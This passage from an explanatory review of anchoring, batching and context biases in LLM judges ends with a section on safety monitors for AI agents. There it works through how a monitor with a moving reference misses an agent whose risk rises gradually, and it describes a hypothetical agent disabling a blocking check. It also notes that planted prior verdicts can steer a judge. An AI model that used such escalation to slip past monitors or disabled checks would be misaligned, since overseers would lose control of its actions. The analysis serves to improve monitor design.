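Someone who wants a better grade for an answer needs a high anchor to work, but Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only failing scores, because accepted answers do not come back for revision in the kind of pipeline they had in mind. Their results show how an old grade can lower a new one, but they tested no prior score above 3.9, so they do not show that a planted 5 would raise a grade. The sloping line for the summary is weak evidence that it might.

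A reference answer with a score attached is the nearest thing to a high anchor in a judge's prompt. While grading a financial advice assistant, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) added one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt and found that the scores of unrelated answers shifted. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, they then tested references at every level of a five-point rubric. Two existing benchmarks supplied the full-mark answers. For each of the four lower levels, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o wrote an answer and the other model checked that it fitted the level. Five judges then graded other answers with one of these references in the prompt.

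When the reference had a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B tended to give the answer they were grading a similar score. References with the full mark of 5 did not have this effect. With a 5-point reference in the prompt, judges agreed with human graders at least as well as under any other condition, and their scores did not bunch at 5. Adding the full-mark reference still changed between 35% and 49% of the grades that judges gave without a reference. Many of those changes must have been corrections, so changed grades should not all be counted as damage.

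Li and colleagues varied the reference's text along with its score, so either could have shifted the judge's scores. But a judge that was only comparing the two texts should have scored answers higher beside a weak reference, and it scored them lower. An experiment that changed only the reference's score and kept its text fixed would settle the question. Some developers use the effect deliberately. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) adds one scored example from the same category to the prompt so that a judge's scale varies less between calls.

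Research on numerical estimates has tested high anchors directly. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions with either a high or a low hint. In 151 of 162 comparisons, the answers differed in the same direction as the hints. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, first asked 11 models whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was above or below a given figure, and then asked for an estimate. They measured the effect with an index that psychologists use:

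index = |median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

An index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, and 1 means that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues called a question anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. GPT-4o was anchored on 37% of the questions, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B on 32% and 33%. In a separate set, the prompt opened with an unrelated number, such as the result of a slot machine, and a question counted if the number moved the estimate by more than 20% on average. This happened on 13% of the questions for GPT-4o, 15% for DeepSeek-R1 and 5% for Qwen3-235B. The two sets are not strictly comparable because the criteria differ, but a number suggested in the question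 seems to influence estimates more than an unrelated one.

Current models resist stray numbers better still, at least on questions of fact. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) used anchors that were 1.5 times too high or too low and told the models they came from an unrelated random-number generator. A similar index, calculated from logarithms, was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It was 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, which means that its estimates shifted almost as much as the anchors did. GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer so many of the questions in a trial run that Jhang dropped the formal test of its anchoring, so its low index may mostly reflect knowledge of the answers.

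### Where in the network the anchor acts

Huang and colleagues also used a technique called causal tracing on one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model on a question and on a corrupted version of it, then restored the original internal values one layer and one token at a time to see which ones brought back the original answer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle of the network's 32 layers, and no more than the words that named the subject of the question. They conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning that the number mixes with nearby words early on and does not reshape the more abstract processing in later layers.

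This evidence comes from ten questions, which the researchers chose from those on which models had shown anchoring. It also comes from a model, Llama-3.1-8B, that behaves differently as a judge. The model was anchored on 35% of the estimation questions, but it was the only judge whose scores did not measurably shift when Kapetanovic and colleagues added a prior score. How strongly anchors affect a model's estimates is evidently a poor guide to how strongly they affect its grading, and the internal causes may differ too. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) examines the internal causes of bias in judges. It looks for a single direction in a judge's internal activity along which scoring bias concentrates, then alters the activity along that direction to test whether scores change.

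### Wrong labels in a compliance check

Kapetanovic and colleagues at the messaging company Infobip also tested anchors on real data with known answers. A compliance system had classified messaging campaigns as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and people had labelled 441 of them by hand. The original classifier, a Llama-3-8B model, had been right on 219 of these and wrong on 222. GPT-4.1 then judged the same 441 campaigns.

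GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's 222 errors when it judged them without a prior verdict, but only 11.3% when the researchers showed it the classifier's wrong label as one. The revision notice alone made almost no difference (23.0%), so the drop came from the label or the attempt number shown with it.

In the 219 cases that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers planted one of the two wrong labels in the prompt. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it changed 17 of its 167 correct verdicts (10.2%) to the planted label. Agreement with the planted label rose by 7.3 points while accuracy fell by 7.8, so nearly all the net loss went to that label. The content of the anchor clearly mattered, because a judge that had merely become stricter or more confused would have spread its new errors over both wrong labels.

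This result is more useful to an attacker than the falling grades, because someone who could write to the field holding the earlier verdict would get a particular label, though only in a minority of cases.

### Step-by-step reasoning and explicit warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two changes to the judge's instructions, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. In one, they asked it to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. In the other, they warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. They tested both changes on a single summary and on the compliance data. Each arrow in the table points from the result without metadata to the result with it.

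| Instructions | Mean score of the summary | Earlier errors corrected | Accuracy on cases first judged correctly | Correct verdicts turned into the planted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 → 3.82 | 21.6% → 11.3% | 76.3% → 68.5% | 10.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 → 3.83 | 36.9% → 22.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% | 13.4% |
| Warning | 4.50 → 4.04 | 29.7% → 22.5% | 74.4% → 74.4% | 4.3% |

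Neither reasoning nor the warning reduced the drop in the summary's score. With reasoning, the drop grew from 0.43 to 0.63, because GPT-4.1 scored the summary higher without metadata and just as low with it. The score also rose by about 0.5 for each extra point of prior score, twice as much as without reasoning. With the warning, the score dropped by 0.46 whatever the prior score was. This fits the idea that the metadata had two effects, a pull towards the prior score and a penalty for having failed before, and that the warning removed only the pull.

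The warning did better on the compliance labels. It left accuracy on the planted cases unchanged, and fewer correct verdicts changed to the planted label. With the warning, GPT-4.1 still corrected fewer of the earlier errors when it saw the label than when it didn't, but no fewer than under the standard instructions without a label. There are too few data to show whether these effects were better or worse with reasoning than with the standard instructions. In the summary test, reasoning used about 18% more tokens per call, and the warning used 6% more.

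Huang and colleagues had equally mixed results with estimates. Telling two small models to think carefully did not reduce the share of anchored questions. Having the model set out its own standard for a good answer before answering cut the share from 35% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B but had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B. Supplying background knowledge raised Llama's share from 35% to 51%. The extra text may have given the model more to anchor on, though Huang and colleagues did not test that. Such instructions need to be tested on the judge and task they will be used for.

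### Claimed majorities

An anchor can also be a claim about what other people think. Lukassen and colleagues compared typed decision models with ordinary LLM judges. They added a sentence to the instructions saying that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people preferred one of the two answers, always the worse one. Five of the eight typed decision models met the researchers' criterion for bias, and none of the five LLM judges from 2026 did.

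Qwen3.8-27B, used as an ordinary judge, changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Perplexity Decider and Clef, both derived from it, changed 26 and 27. As with position bias, the study does not show whether the later training, the form of the request or the lack of an explanation causes the difference.

A claimed majority of 90% moved every typed decision model more than one of 60%. A sensible reader would also give more weight to the larger majority in a real poll, and the instructions told the judges to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants, but not other people's opinions. Still, the claim was false, and a judge used for its independent opinion should not rely on a poll. The claim appeared in the instructions, outside both answers, where an ordinary competitor usually cannot write. The result therefore applies most directly to platforms that pass votes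 or ratings on to a judge, where anyone who could inflate the votes could also influence the verdict.

Some of the effect may come from simply adding text. Lukassen and colleagues cite an earlier test of Jev, one of the five models with a bias, in which appending an opinion changed 12.1% of its decisions and appending two unrelated sentences changed 4.6%.

Model names had a similar effect. When the researchers attributed the worse answer to a famous strong model and the better one to an old weak model, three typed decision models showed a bias, and again no 2026 LLM judge did.

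### Padding, citations and tone

A competitor can change its answer's length, tone or display of authority without improving the content. These features are part of the same problem, although they are not anchors because they don't present the judge with a particular verdict. Current LLM judges handle them no better than the typed decision models do.

The effect of padding has changed direction over time and differs between judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. All five of the 2026 LLM judges penalize it, strongly enough that padding the better answer counts as a bias in each of them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a similar split within one set of judges. Three of them, including a Llama model, preferred answers with added filler, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter version. All of them usually, and correctly, preferred the longer answer when the other had been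 cut short.

Invented citations also made judges less likely to choose the answer that contained them. Lukassen and colleagues added a fake book, web address or quotation to one answer. When it was on the worse answer, the accuracy of the median typed decision model rose from 66% to 81%. When it was on the better answer, accuracy fell to 41%. Testing only the worse answers would have suggested that citations make these judges more accurate. Penalizing an answer for a fake source may be good judgment, but finding out would require a test with real citations.

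Emotional tone had the largest effect. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful voice, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 LLM judges also showed a bias. Part of the drop could be justified, because the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. Padding, fake references and dramatic language now tend to lose an answer votes, so they are more useful to a competitor who can alter a rival's answer than to one who can only write their own.

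### When an earlier score is evidence

Whether a judge errs in following an earlier score depends on how much the score reveals about the answer. Suppose that an earlier reviewer's score a equals the answer's true quality plus a random error with variance s_a², that the judge's own reading x equals the true quality plus an independent error with variance s_x², and that the judge has no other information. The most accurate estimate is then

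w × a + (1 − w) × x, where w = s_x² / (s_x² + s_a²)

A judge should give a reviewer's score a weight of one half if the reviewer is as reliable as the judge, and no weight if the score is a random number. The weight also depends on how well the judge can assess the answer itself. If it can do so almost perfectly, it should ignore even a good reviewer, and if it can't assess the answer at all, it should copy the reviewer's score.

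*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B anchors for general-knowledge questions and for quantities the researchers had made up. The median index was exactly 0 on general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 on the invented quantities, where the model more or less returned the anchor. The researchers called this mechanical in early drafts, but later gave equal weight to the reading that using the anchor is rational because it is the only information in the prompt. People differ from the model between these extremes, where they know something and still lean on the anchor, but the experiment had no questions of that kind.

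Most grading falls in that middle region, because a judge can tell a good deal about an essay's quality without being sure of the grade. The results of Kapetanovic and colleagues contradict the formula's suggestion that anchors should matter least where answers are easiest to check. Replies to factual questions lost 0.34 of a point on average, the most of any category. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) links anchoring to training as well as to confidence, and a judge's training may affect how much it defers to a colleague's score even when it could have checked the answer itself.

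The source of a number should matter too, which experimenters can test by changing how they describe the same number. AnchorBench, a 2026 test set by Borjigin and colleagues, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, according to Jhang. Jhang showed models the same high and low figures either as random output or as values from a reliable source, and found no uniform pattern across models. The results were clearer when Jhang asked models which of two everyday options was better for a person. Labeling one option as the current arrangement or the default, and saying that it had been picked at random, often had little effect, while a recommendation from an independent adviser who had looked into the person's circumstances had a large effect. These models can evidently tell an arbitrary label from informed advice when the prompt says which is which.

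The judges in the revision experiment had no such help, since their prompts presented a random number as a genuine grade. But they were also told that the answer was a revision, so the grade apparently belonged to an earlier draft that they could not see. They could infer something about the author from a failing grade, but not much about whether the author had since fixed the draft.

On the compliance data, GPT-4.1 without any label was right on 48 of the 222 cases that the original classifier had got wrong and 167 of the other 219, an overall accuracy of 49%. The original classifier's accuracy was 50%, so its labels were as good a guide as GPT-4.1's own judgment, and a judge that gave them weight might have been more accurate overall. When shown the wrong labels, GPT-4.1 corrected 23 fewer of the classifier's errors. Showing the right labels on the other 219 cases could have corrected some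 of the 52 that GPT-4.1 got wrong without a label, but the researchers planted wrong labels there instead. Their experiment therefore shows that a wrong label does harm, but not whether the real mixture of right and wrong labels would.

Showing a reviewer an earlier score, even a useful one, can make the final result less accurate if the operator plans to combine both scores. Suppose two equally reliable reviewers score an answer and the operator averages the results. If they work independently, the average has half the error variance of a single score. Now suppose the second reviewer sees the first score and gives it a weight of one half, which gives the best possible estimate from the two readings. The operator's average then counts the first reviewer's reading twice, giving it three quarters of the weight, and the error variance rises from 0.5 to 0.625 of a single reviewer's.

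## Favourable examples and earlier verdicts

A prior score is a judgment of the same answer the judge is about to grade. The context often also contains judgments of other things, such as worked examples that show how to apply the rubric, the judge's earlier verdicts in the conversation, or other reviewers' opinions. Each can push the next verdict in either direction.

| Earlier material | Assimilation would mean | Contrast would mean | Who can usually choose it |
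|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Examples marked "accept" make the judge more lenient | The same examples make it stricter | The operator who writes the prompt |
| Other items in the conversation | An average answer scores higher after good ones | It scores lower after good ones | The operator, through the make-up and order of batches |
| Other reviewers' opinions | A favourable first review raises the final verdict | It lowers the final verdict | The platform that orders the reviews, or an early reviewer where software keeps the order of arrival |

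The evidence so far points to assimilation for worked examples and mostly to contrast for items in a batch.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A developer who wants a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative can put a few sorted reviews in the prompt. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues showed that GPT-3, given such examples, favoured whichever label was more common among them (majority-label bias) and the labels nearest the end of the list (recency bias). In 2022, Min and colleagues found that the mix of labels affected the output more than their correctness did, and Lu and colleagues found that reordering the examples could change accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

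Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether judges inherit the first of these biases. They gave their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, a question about a video, a reference answer and another model's answer, which it accepted or rejected. The prompt also included four worked examples with verdicts, and the researchers changed only these examples. Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two question sets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

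| Examples in the prompt | NExT-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected | MSVD-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2 and 2 (one set) | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2 and 2 (another set) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |
| Human labels | 56.5% | | 63.5% | |

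The accept-heavy examples raised the judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human rate, while the reject-heavy examples had no comparable effect. Yet the total number of errors hardly changed. On NExT-QA, the judge made 73 errors with the accept-heavy set and between 63 and 82 with the others. Wrong acceptances had replaced wrong rejections, so a developer who checked only how often the judge agreed with people would not have noticed the shift.

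Ahmad and colleagues conclude that examples can inflate a judge's scores but not deflate them. The evidence that examples cannot deflate scores is thin, since they tested only one reject-heavy set and no ratio more extreme than three to one. The accept-heavy set also had a different mix of question types. Runs with a single example partly support the main finding, since measured accuracy averaged 5 points higher on NExT-QA and 7 points higher on MSVD-QA when that example was an acceptance. But on NExT-QA, one of the two accepting examples led to slightly lower measured accuracy (58.4%) than one of the two rejecting examples (58.7%).

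The researchers attribute this to the judge's existing lean towards acceptance, which accepting examples reinforced and rejecting examples first had to cancel. The table shows little sign of such a lean. With balanced examples, the judge's acceptance rate was within 2.5 points of the human rate, sometimes above and sometimes below. The researchers could have tested the idea directly by recording the judge's probabilities, but they did not.

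Llama-3.1-8B's scores barely changed in Kapetanovic and colleagues' prior-score test, so a judge that resists one kind of earlier judgment may still follow another.

An operator can exploit this bias by choosing the examples, without changing any answer. Developers can also introduce it by accident, because they tend to illustrate a rubric with good answers. If all systems in a comparison are scored with the same prompt, their scores may rise together. The distortion matters more when a company compares a score from its own prompt with a score someone else obtained using a different prompt.

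Ahmad and colleagues found that the choice of example strongly affected measured accuracy. With one example in the prompt, accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% across five draws. The best draw scored 16 points higher than a prompt without examples, but the average of all five was only 6 points higher, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In these runs the example could influence the model that wrote the answers as well as the judge. The study kept the order of the examples fixed, so it did not test for recency bias.

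### Strong and weak neighbours

Search engine developers need labels for how relevant each document is to a query. In 2013 Scholer and colleagues found that human assessors rate later documents more generously if the first ones are poor, an effect known as threshold priming. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), Chen, Liu and colleagues tested whether language models show the same effect. For each of ten queries, they took four or eight passages that human assessors had rated 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. They put these after passages rated 3 or after passages rated 0, and had the model score the whole batch.

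On a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4o gave the test passages an average score of 2.11 after eight irrelevant passages and 1.01 after eight excellent ones. Over all ten queries, the averages were 2.06 and 1.29. When only four passages came before the eight test passages, the gap shrank from 0.77 to 0.50. This contrast effect is large for a four-level scale with every level defined in the prompt. No condition had the model score the test passages alone, so the gap does not show whether the excellent passages lowered the scores or the irrelevant ones raised them.

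Scores from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B moved in the same direction. Scores from Llama 2 70B did too in the shortest batches, but in the longest ones they were slightly higher after excellent passages. The direction can therefore depend on batch length as well as the model.

In a follow-up, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken the effect by telling models to imitate people with particular personalities. An agreeable personality narrowed the gap in all eight batch settings for two Llama 3 models and in none for GPT-3.5. The researchers did not check whether the scores became more accurate, and a narrower gap doesn't establish that they did, because a judge that gave every passage a 2 would also show no priming.

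Contrast persists in the three newer judges that Li and Ding tested. In their fitted models, only the immediately preceding verdict mattered for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an acceptance one, two or three places back lowered the log-odds of acceptance by 1.06, 0.38 and 0.31 respectively. A proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance after three rejections would have about a 15% chance after three acceptances. The first proposal in a batch got a log-odds bonus of 1.88, which would give the same proposal an 87% chance. An operator could therefore help a proposal considerably with this judge by putting it first.

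### How many decisions depend on the batch

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) counted how many individual verdicts change, which a gap between averages does not show. They had open-weight models grade 2,000 online comments for harm, 2,000 short student answers, and 2,000 reviews for their star rating, both alone and in random batches of 25. Qwen3-4B marked one student's answer correct when it graded the answer alone, partly correct in two batches, and correct in a third.

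For five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, a new random batch changed 11–22% of decisions on harm and student answers. Trivial edits, such as renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction, changed at most 4–8%, which was 6.5 to 13.3 points less than a new batch did. For four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, a new batch changed 6–15% of decisions, 4 to 9 points more than trivial edits did. Star ratings were easy for the smaller models, and only 3–4% of those decisions changed.

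Accuracy checks miss most of this, because two sets of decisions can be equally accurate and still disagree if they are wrong about different items. For the smaller models, batching changed AUROC, a measure of how well the scores separate the two classes, by no more than 0.033. Pipal and colleagues, whom Xie and Alanwar cite, had judged batches of 25 to 100 items safe for most current models because they cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

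The mathematics of thresholds also makes small effects look worse in decisions than in scores. Let D be the share of the variance in a judge's underlying scores that comes from the batch. If the cut-off is at the median and D is small, the share of decisions that differ between two batches is about

√(2D) / π

When D is 1%, 4.5% of decisions differ, and when D is 10%, about 14% do. The number of changed decisions grows with the square root of D, so cutting the batch's influence to a quarter only halves it.

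Most of the influence came from the item's own position and the order of the other items. The choice of neighbours accounted for 11–22%, which shuffling a batch cannot remove. When Xie and Alanwar graded each batch in nine orders and took the majority verdict, 52–60% of the differences between batches remained.

They also edited the models' output partway through to test whether the effect came from the other answers in the batch or from the judge's own earlier verdicts. Replacing the verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the answers changed 9–26%. Hiding the earlier verdicts but leaving the other answers in view would therefore still not make the judgments independent.

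Batching shifts some verdicts in a consistent direction. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it read them alone and 31% when it read them in batches. Even the majority verdict of fifteen random batches differed from the single-item verdict on 8–18% of items. Where the two disagreed, the batch majority matched the human label more often in four of ten combinations of model and task, so the single-item verdict is not always better. Its advantage is that nobody can change it by choosing the neighbouring items.

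### Five to fifty earlier verdicts

Temkit tested the effect of earlier verdicts in a conversation, where each item and its answer take up a turn. Twelve models from five providers answered one of three yes/no questions: whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The experiment repeated everything ten times and took 84,088 calls.

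History changed the majority verdict in 15.3% of the 8,387 combinations of model, item, type of history and length. The share was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Some of these changes must be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain most of them, because without any history the models gave the same verdict about 97% of the time when asked again.

The direction of the effect needs care, because the paper contradicts itself. Temkit defines the bias score as

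P(target answer, with history) − P(target answer, without history)

The target is "no" after a mostly negative or balanced history and "yes" after a mostly positive one.

| History | Reported mean score | Change in "yes" answers, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | +10 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5 points |

By the formula, every kind of history produced more "yes" answers. The abstract and much of the discussion instead state that history pushes models towards "no" and that negative history has the strongest effect, but the detailed results support the formula. Without history, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B gave "yes" probabilities of 0.13 and 0.14, and both probabilities were higher after every history that Temkit tried. An appendix lists five comments that Nano rejected all ten times when it saw them alone and accepted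 all ten times after mostly "no" verdicts.

The paper's headline figure, a shift of about five points towards "no", is an average of scores whose signs mean different things. On a common scale, the three histories raised "yes" answers by about 9 points on average. There was also a contrast effect, in line with Li and Ding's results, with "yes" about 6 points more likely after mostly "no" verdicts than after mostly "yes" ones.

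The exact size of the effect is uncertain because about 7% of responses contained no clear yes or no, most of them from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6. Temkit's standardised effect is 0.17, but it could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32 under the most extreme assumptions about the missing answers.

Verdicts shifted about twice as much on items where a model's answers varied without history as on items where it always gave the same answer (standardised effects of 0.36 and 0.15). Xie and Alanwar also found that models changed more decisions on items they were unsure about, and such borderline cases are often the reason for using a judge.

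On average, 50 earlier turns had no more effect than five. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two models that Temkit examined more closely, was an exception. As the history grew from 5 turns to 50, its probability of "yes" rose by a further 0.04 after mostly "no" verdicts and 0.13 after mostly "yes" ones. The type of history mattered more than its length. On code review, 50 turns with an even mix of verdicts produced shifts of 30 points for Nano and 45 for Llama, while 50 trivia questions and answers produced shifts of 5 and 18.

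These figures also cast doubt on the paper's finding that the position of biased turns does not matter. Temkit put five mostly negative turns at the start, at the end or throughout a history of 45 balanced turns, and found shifts of 36, 39 and 38 points for the same two models on code review. But the balanced history alone shifted them by about 38 points on average. The five turns may have had no effect in any position, in which case the test cannot show whether their position matters.

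### Batching advice and its cost

Temkit's main advice is to judge every item in a new context. An operator who cannot do this should at least use a new context for items on which the judge is uncertain, and should shuffle the rest and mix likely acceptances with likely rejections.

The evidence for mixing is weak. In a separate test, three models worked through 21 items in one conversation. When clearly good items came first and clearly bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% early on to 100% by position 14. Temkit calls this drift but acknowledges in an appendix that it is confounded, since a fair judge would show the same rise as the items went from good to bad. Compared with verdicts in fresh contexts, the sorted order had almost no average effect (−0.015), and the mixed order had a larger one (−0.116). A better reason to shuffle is that it stops an operator from giving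 the same item a favourable place every time.

Temkit assumes that fresh contexts are expensive because they give up caching, the discount that providers offer on text they have already processed. Xie and Alanwar show that this need not be so. If S is the number of tokens in the shared instructions, L the number in one item, k the batch size and c the price of a cached token relative to a new one, the input costs per item are

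- one item per prompt, with cached instructions: cS + L
- a batch of k items, without caching: S/k + L

With caching, a judge with a long rubric can assess items separately fairly cheaply. If the instructions take 1,000 tokens, each item takes 100, and cached tokens are a tenth of the price, judging items separately costs the equivalent of 200 tokens per item, compared with 140 in batches of 25. Without caching, judging them separately would cost 1,100 tokens per item. The saving requires the instructions to come before the item, and some providers cache the opening of a prompt only if it is at least 512 to 4,096 tokens long, depending on the model.

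### The first review in a meta-review

At a scientific conference, a senior reviewer reads the reports on a paper and writes a meta-review that recommends acceptance or rejection. Here the earlier opinions are evidence that the senior reviewer should use, but their order should not affect the recommendation.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning*, regressed the final decision on the reviewers' scores for 50 papers to estimate each report's weight. The first report's weight was 0.255 when GPT-4o made the decision and 0.193 when the human committee did. This is assimilation to the first opinion, and it could give more influence to a reviewer who submits early to a platform that lists reports by time of arrival.

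The result is suggestive at best, because fifty papers are few for estimating five weights and the researchers report no experiment that put the same reports in a different order. The first reports may have differed from the others in ways that affected GPT-4o more than the committee. The researchers attribute the result to the model's attention to early text but do not test this. Rotating the reports so that each appears first would show whether the order matters.

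They also report that models conform to the majority of reviewers much more than people do. However, their coefficient is the share of papers on which the majority matched the committee's actual decision, counting only papers where the model sided with the majority, so it does not measure conformity. The human committee always scores 1.00 because its own decision is the standard.

Order may hardly matter when there are many more opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarise 500 or 1,000 public comments and measured how well the summary represented the comment at each position. Neither model showed a consistent trend from the start of the list to the end. But the analysis averaged over groups of twenty positions, so it could have missed an advantage for the first comment.

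### A weak third candidate

Adding a candidate can also change the choice between two others. Under a standard rule of rational choice, a judge that prefers A to B should not switch to B merely because C is added. People predictably break this rule when C is a decoy, an option worse than B in every respect but not worse than A in every respect. B then looks better by comparison and wins more often. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted the classic consumer experiment on this effect to language models, with a third product brand as the decoy.

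*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found the effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they chose between job applicants. The models became more likely to choose one of two applicants when a third, inferior to that applicant, was added. Results differed considerably between the two models and between numerical and ranked qualifications.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found different behaviour in Jev, a newer typed decision model, on classification tasks with a correct answer and a rival. Adding an option that resembled the rival took probability from the rival and moved the log-odds towards the correct answer by about 0.10, enough to turn an even split into 52.5 to 47.5. Adding an unrelated option had an effect of 0.05 or less. Replacing the options' names with neutral ones did not weaken the effect, so Jev was responding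 to what the options meant.

The extra candidate helped the one it resembled in the hiring test but hurt it in the test with Jev. This may be because the hiring decoys were plainly inferior, while a near-copy of a rival is a plausible choice that can take some of the rival's support. The models and tasks also differed. Either way, an operator who decides which candidates appear together can influence the result without changing any answer or its position. Running each pair separately removes the third candidate's influence.

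## Gradual framing and the judgment of safety monitors

The essays or proposals in a batch are usually unrelated, but an agent's steps follow from each other, and each can change how the next one looks to a monitor. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads a settings file, edits it, edits a second file that other programs share, and then switches off a check that was blocking the test. Each step goes only a little further than the one before. A monitor that compares each step with the last may approve all four, although it would have stopped the agent if the fourth had come first. Comparing every step with what the user authorised keeps the standard fixed.

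### A moving reference and a fixed limit

The numbers in this example are an illustration and do not describe any real monitor. An agent's actions carry a risk between 0 and 10, which starts at 0 and rises by 0.3 at every step. The monitor keeps a reference value for what is normal, also 0 at the start. At each step it measures the gap between the new risk and the reference, raises an alarm if the gap reaches 1, and then moves the reference halfway to the new risk. With x for the risk and r for the reference,

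gap_t = x_t − r_(t−1)

r_t = r_(t−1) + ½ × gap_t

The first gap is 0.3, and the reference moves up to 0.15. At step 2 the risk is 0.6, so the gap is 0.45. Each new gap is half the old one plus 0.3, so the gap settles at 0.6, the only value this rule leaves unchanged. It never reaches 1, however high the risk climbs. The risk crosses a fixed limit of 5 at step 17, when it reaches 5.1.

If the risk rises by d per step and the reference closes a fraction a of the gap between them at each step, the gap settles at d/a. With a at 0.5 and the alarm threshold at 1, the monitor misses any steady rise of 0.5 or less per step. A sudden jump of 1 or more triggers the alarm immediately, so a developer who tested the monitor only on abrupt violations would think it worked well.

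A cumulative check adds the gaps together. Quality engineers use the same idea, known as a CUSUM chart, to spot a machine that is slowly going out of adjustment. One version is

total_t = max(0, total_(t−1) + gap_t − 0.2)

where the allowance of 0.2 lets small fluctuations drain away. With an alarm at 2, this check fires at step 7.

| Step | Risk (fixed limit 5) | Gap (alarm at 1) | Running total (alarm at 2) |
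|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 0.60 | 2.20 (alarm) |
| 17 | 5.1 (alarm) | 0.60 | 6.20 |

The running total uses the same moving reference as the failed alarm, but it adds up gaps that point the same way. It still misses a rise in risk of 0.1 per step or less, because the gap never exceeds the allowance and the total stays at zero. The fixed limit catches a rise of 0.1 per step just after step 50.

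Both alternatives also produce false alarms. A session that legitimately moves from reading code to deploying it builds up a total, and a fixed limit of 5 would interrupt an authorised security test at its first command. These false alarms are why a developer might want a monitor to adapt to the session.

### How well monitors score a single case

Unlike real monitors, the toy monitor measures the risk of each step exactly. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples of question answering, coding and reasoning, half of which contained misbehaviour. The misbehaviour included breaches of explicit safety rules, answers biased by a hint in the prompt, and gaming of a test. They measured the miss rate, the share of misbehaviour that a monitor passes, and the false alarm rate, the share of benign examples that it flags. Most models that did better on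 one rate did worse on the other, and open models missed more misbehaviour than proprietary ones. Training a small open model on 153,581 further examples helped with similar misbehaviour but did not reliably help with unfamiliar kinds.

Some of these failures happen because the monitor hasn't been told what standard to apply. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine models whether an assistant's reply had leaked another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was plainly the wrong kind, such as a blood group where a delivery address should be, and a 20-line program caught every case. The models scored 60.9% on average, while guessing would score 50%. Xu then added one sentence asking whether the value was the right kind for the field, and the average for the seven models that took both tests rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

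The result comes from models that are no longer current, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and involves a leaked address rather than gradual escalation. But it suggests that a monitor may need an explicit criterion to use evidence it already has. A monitor asked only whether something looks wrong must find its own point of comparison, and the nearest one is the previous step.

### Sessions that escalate

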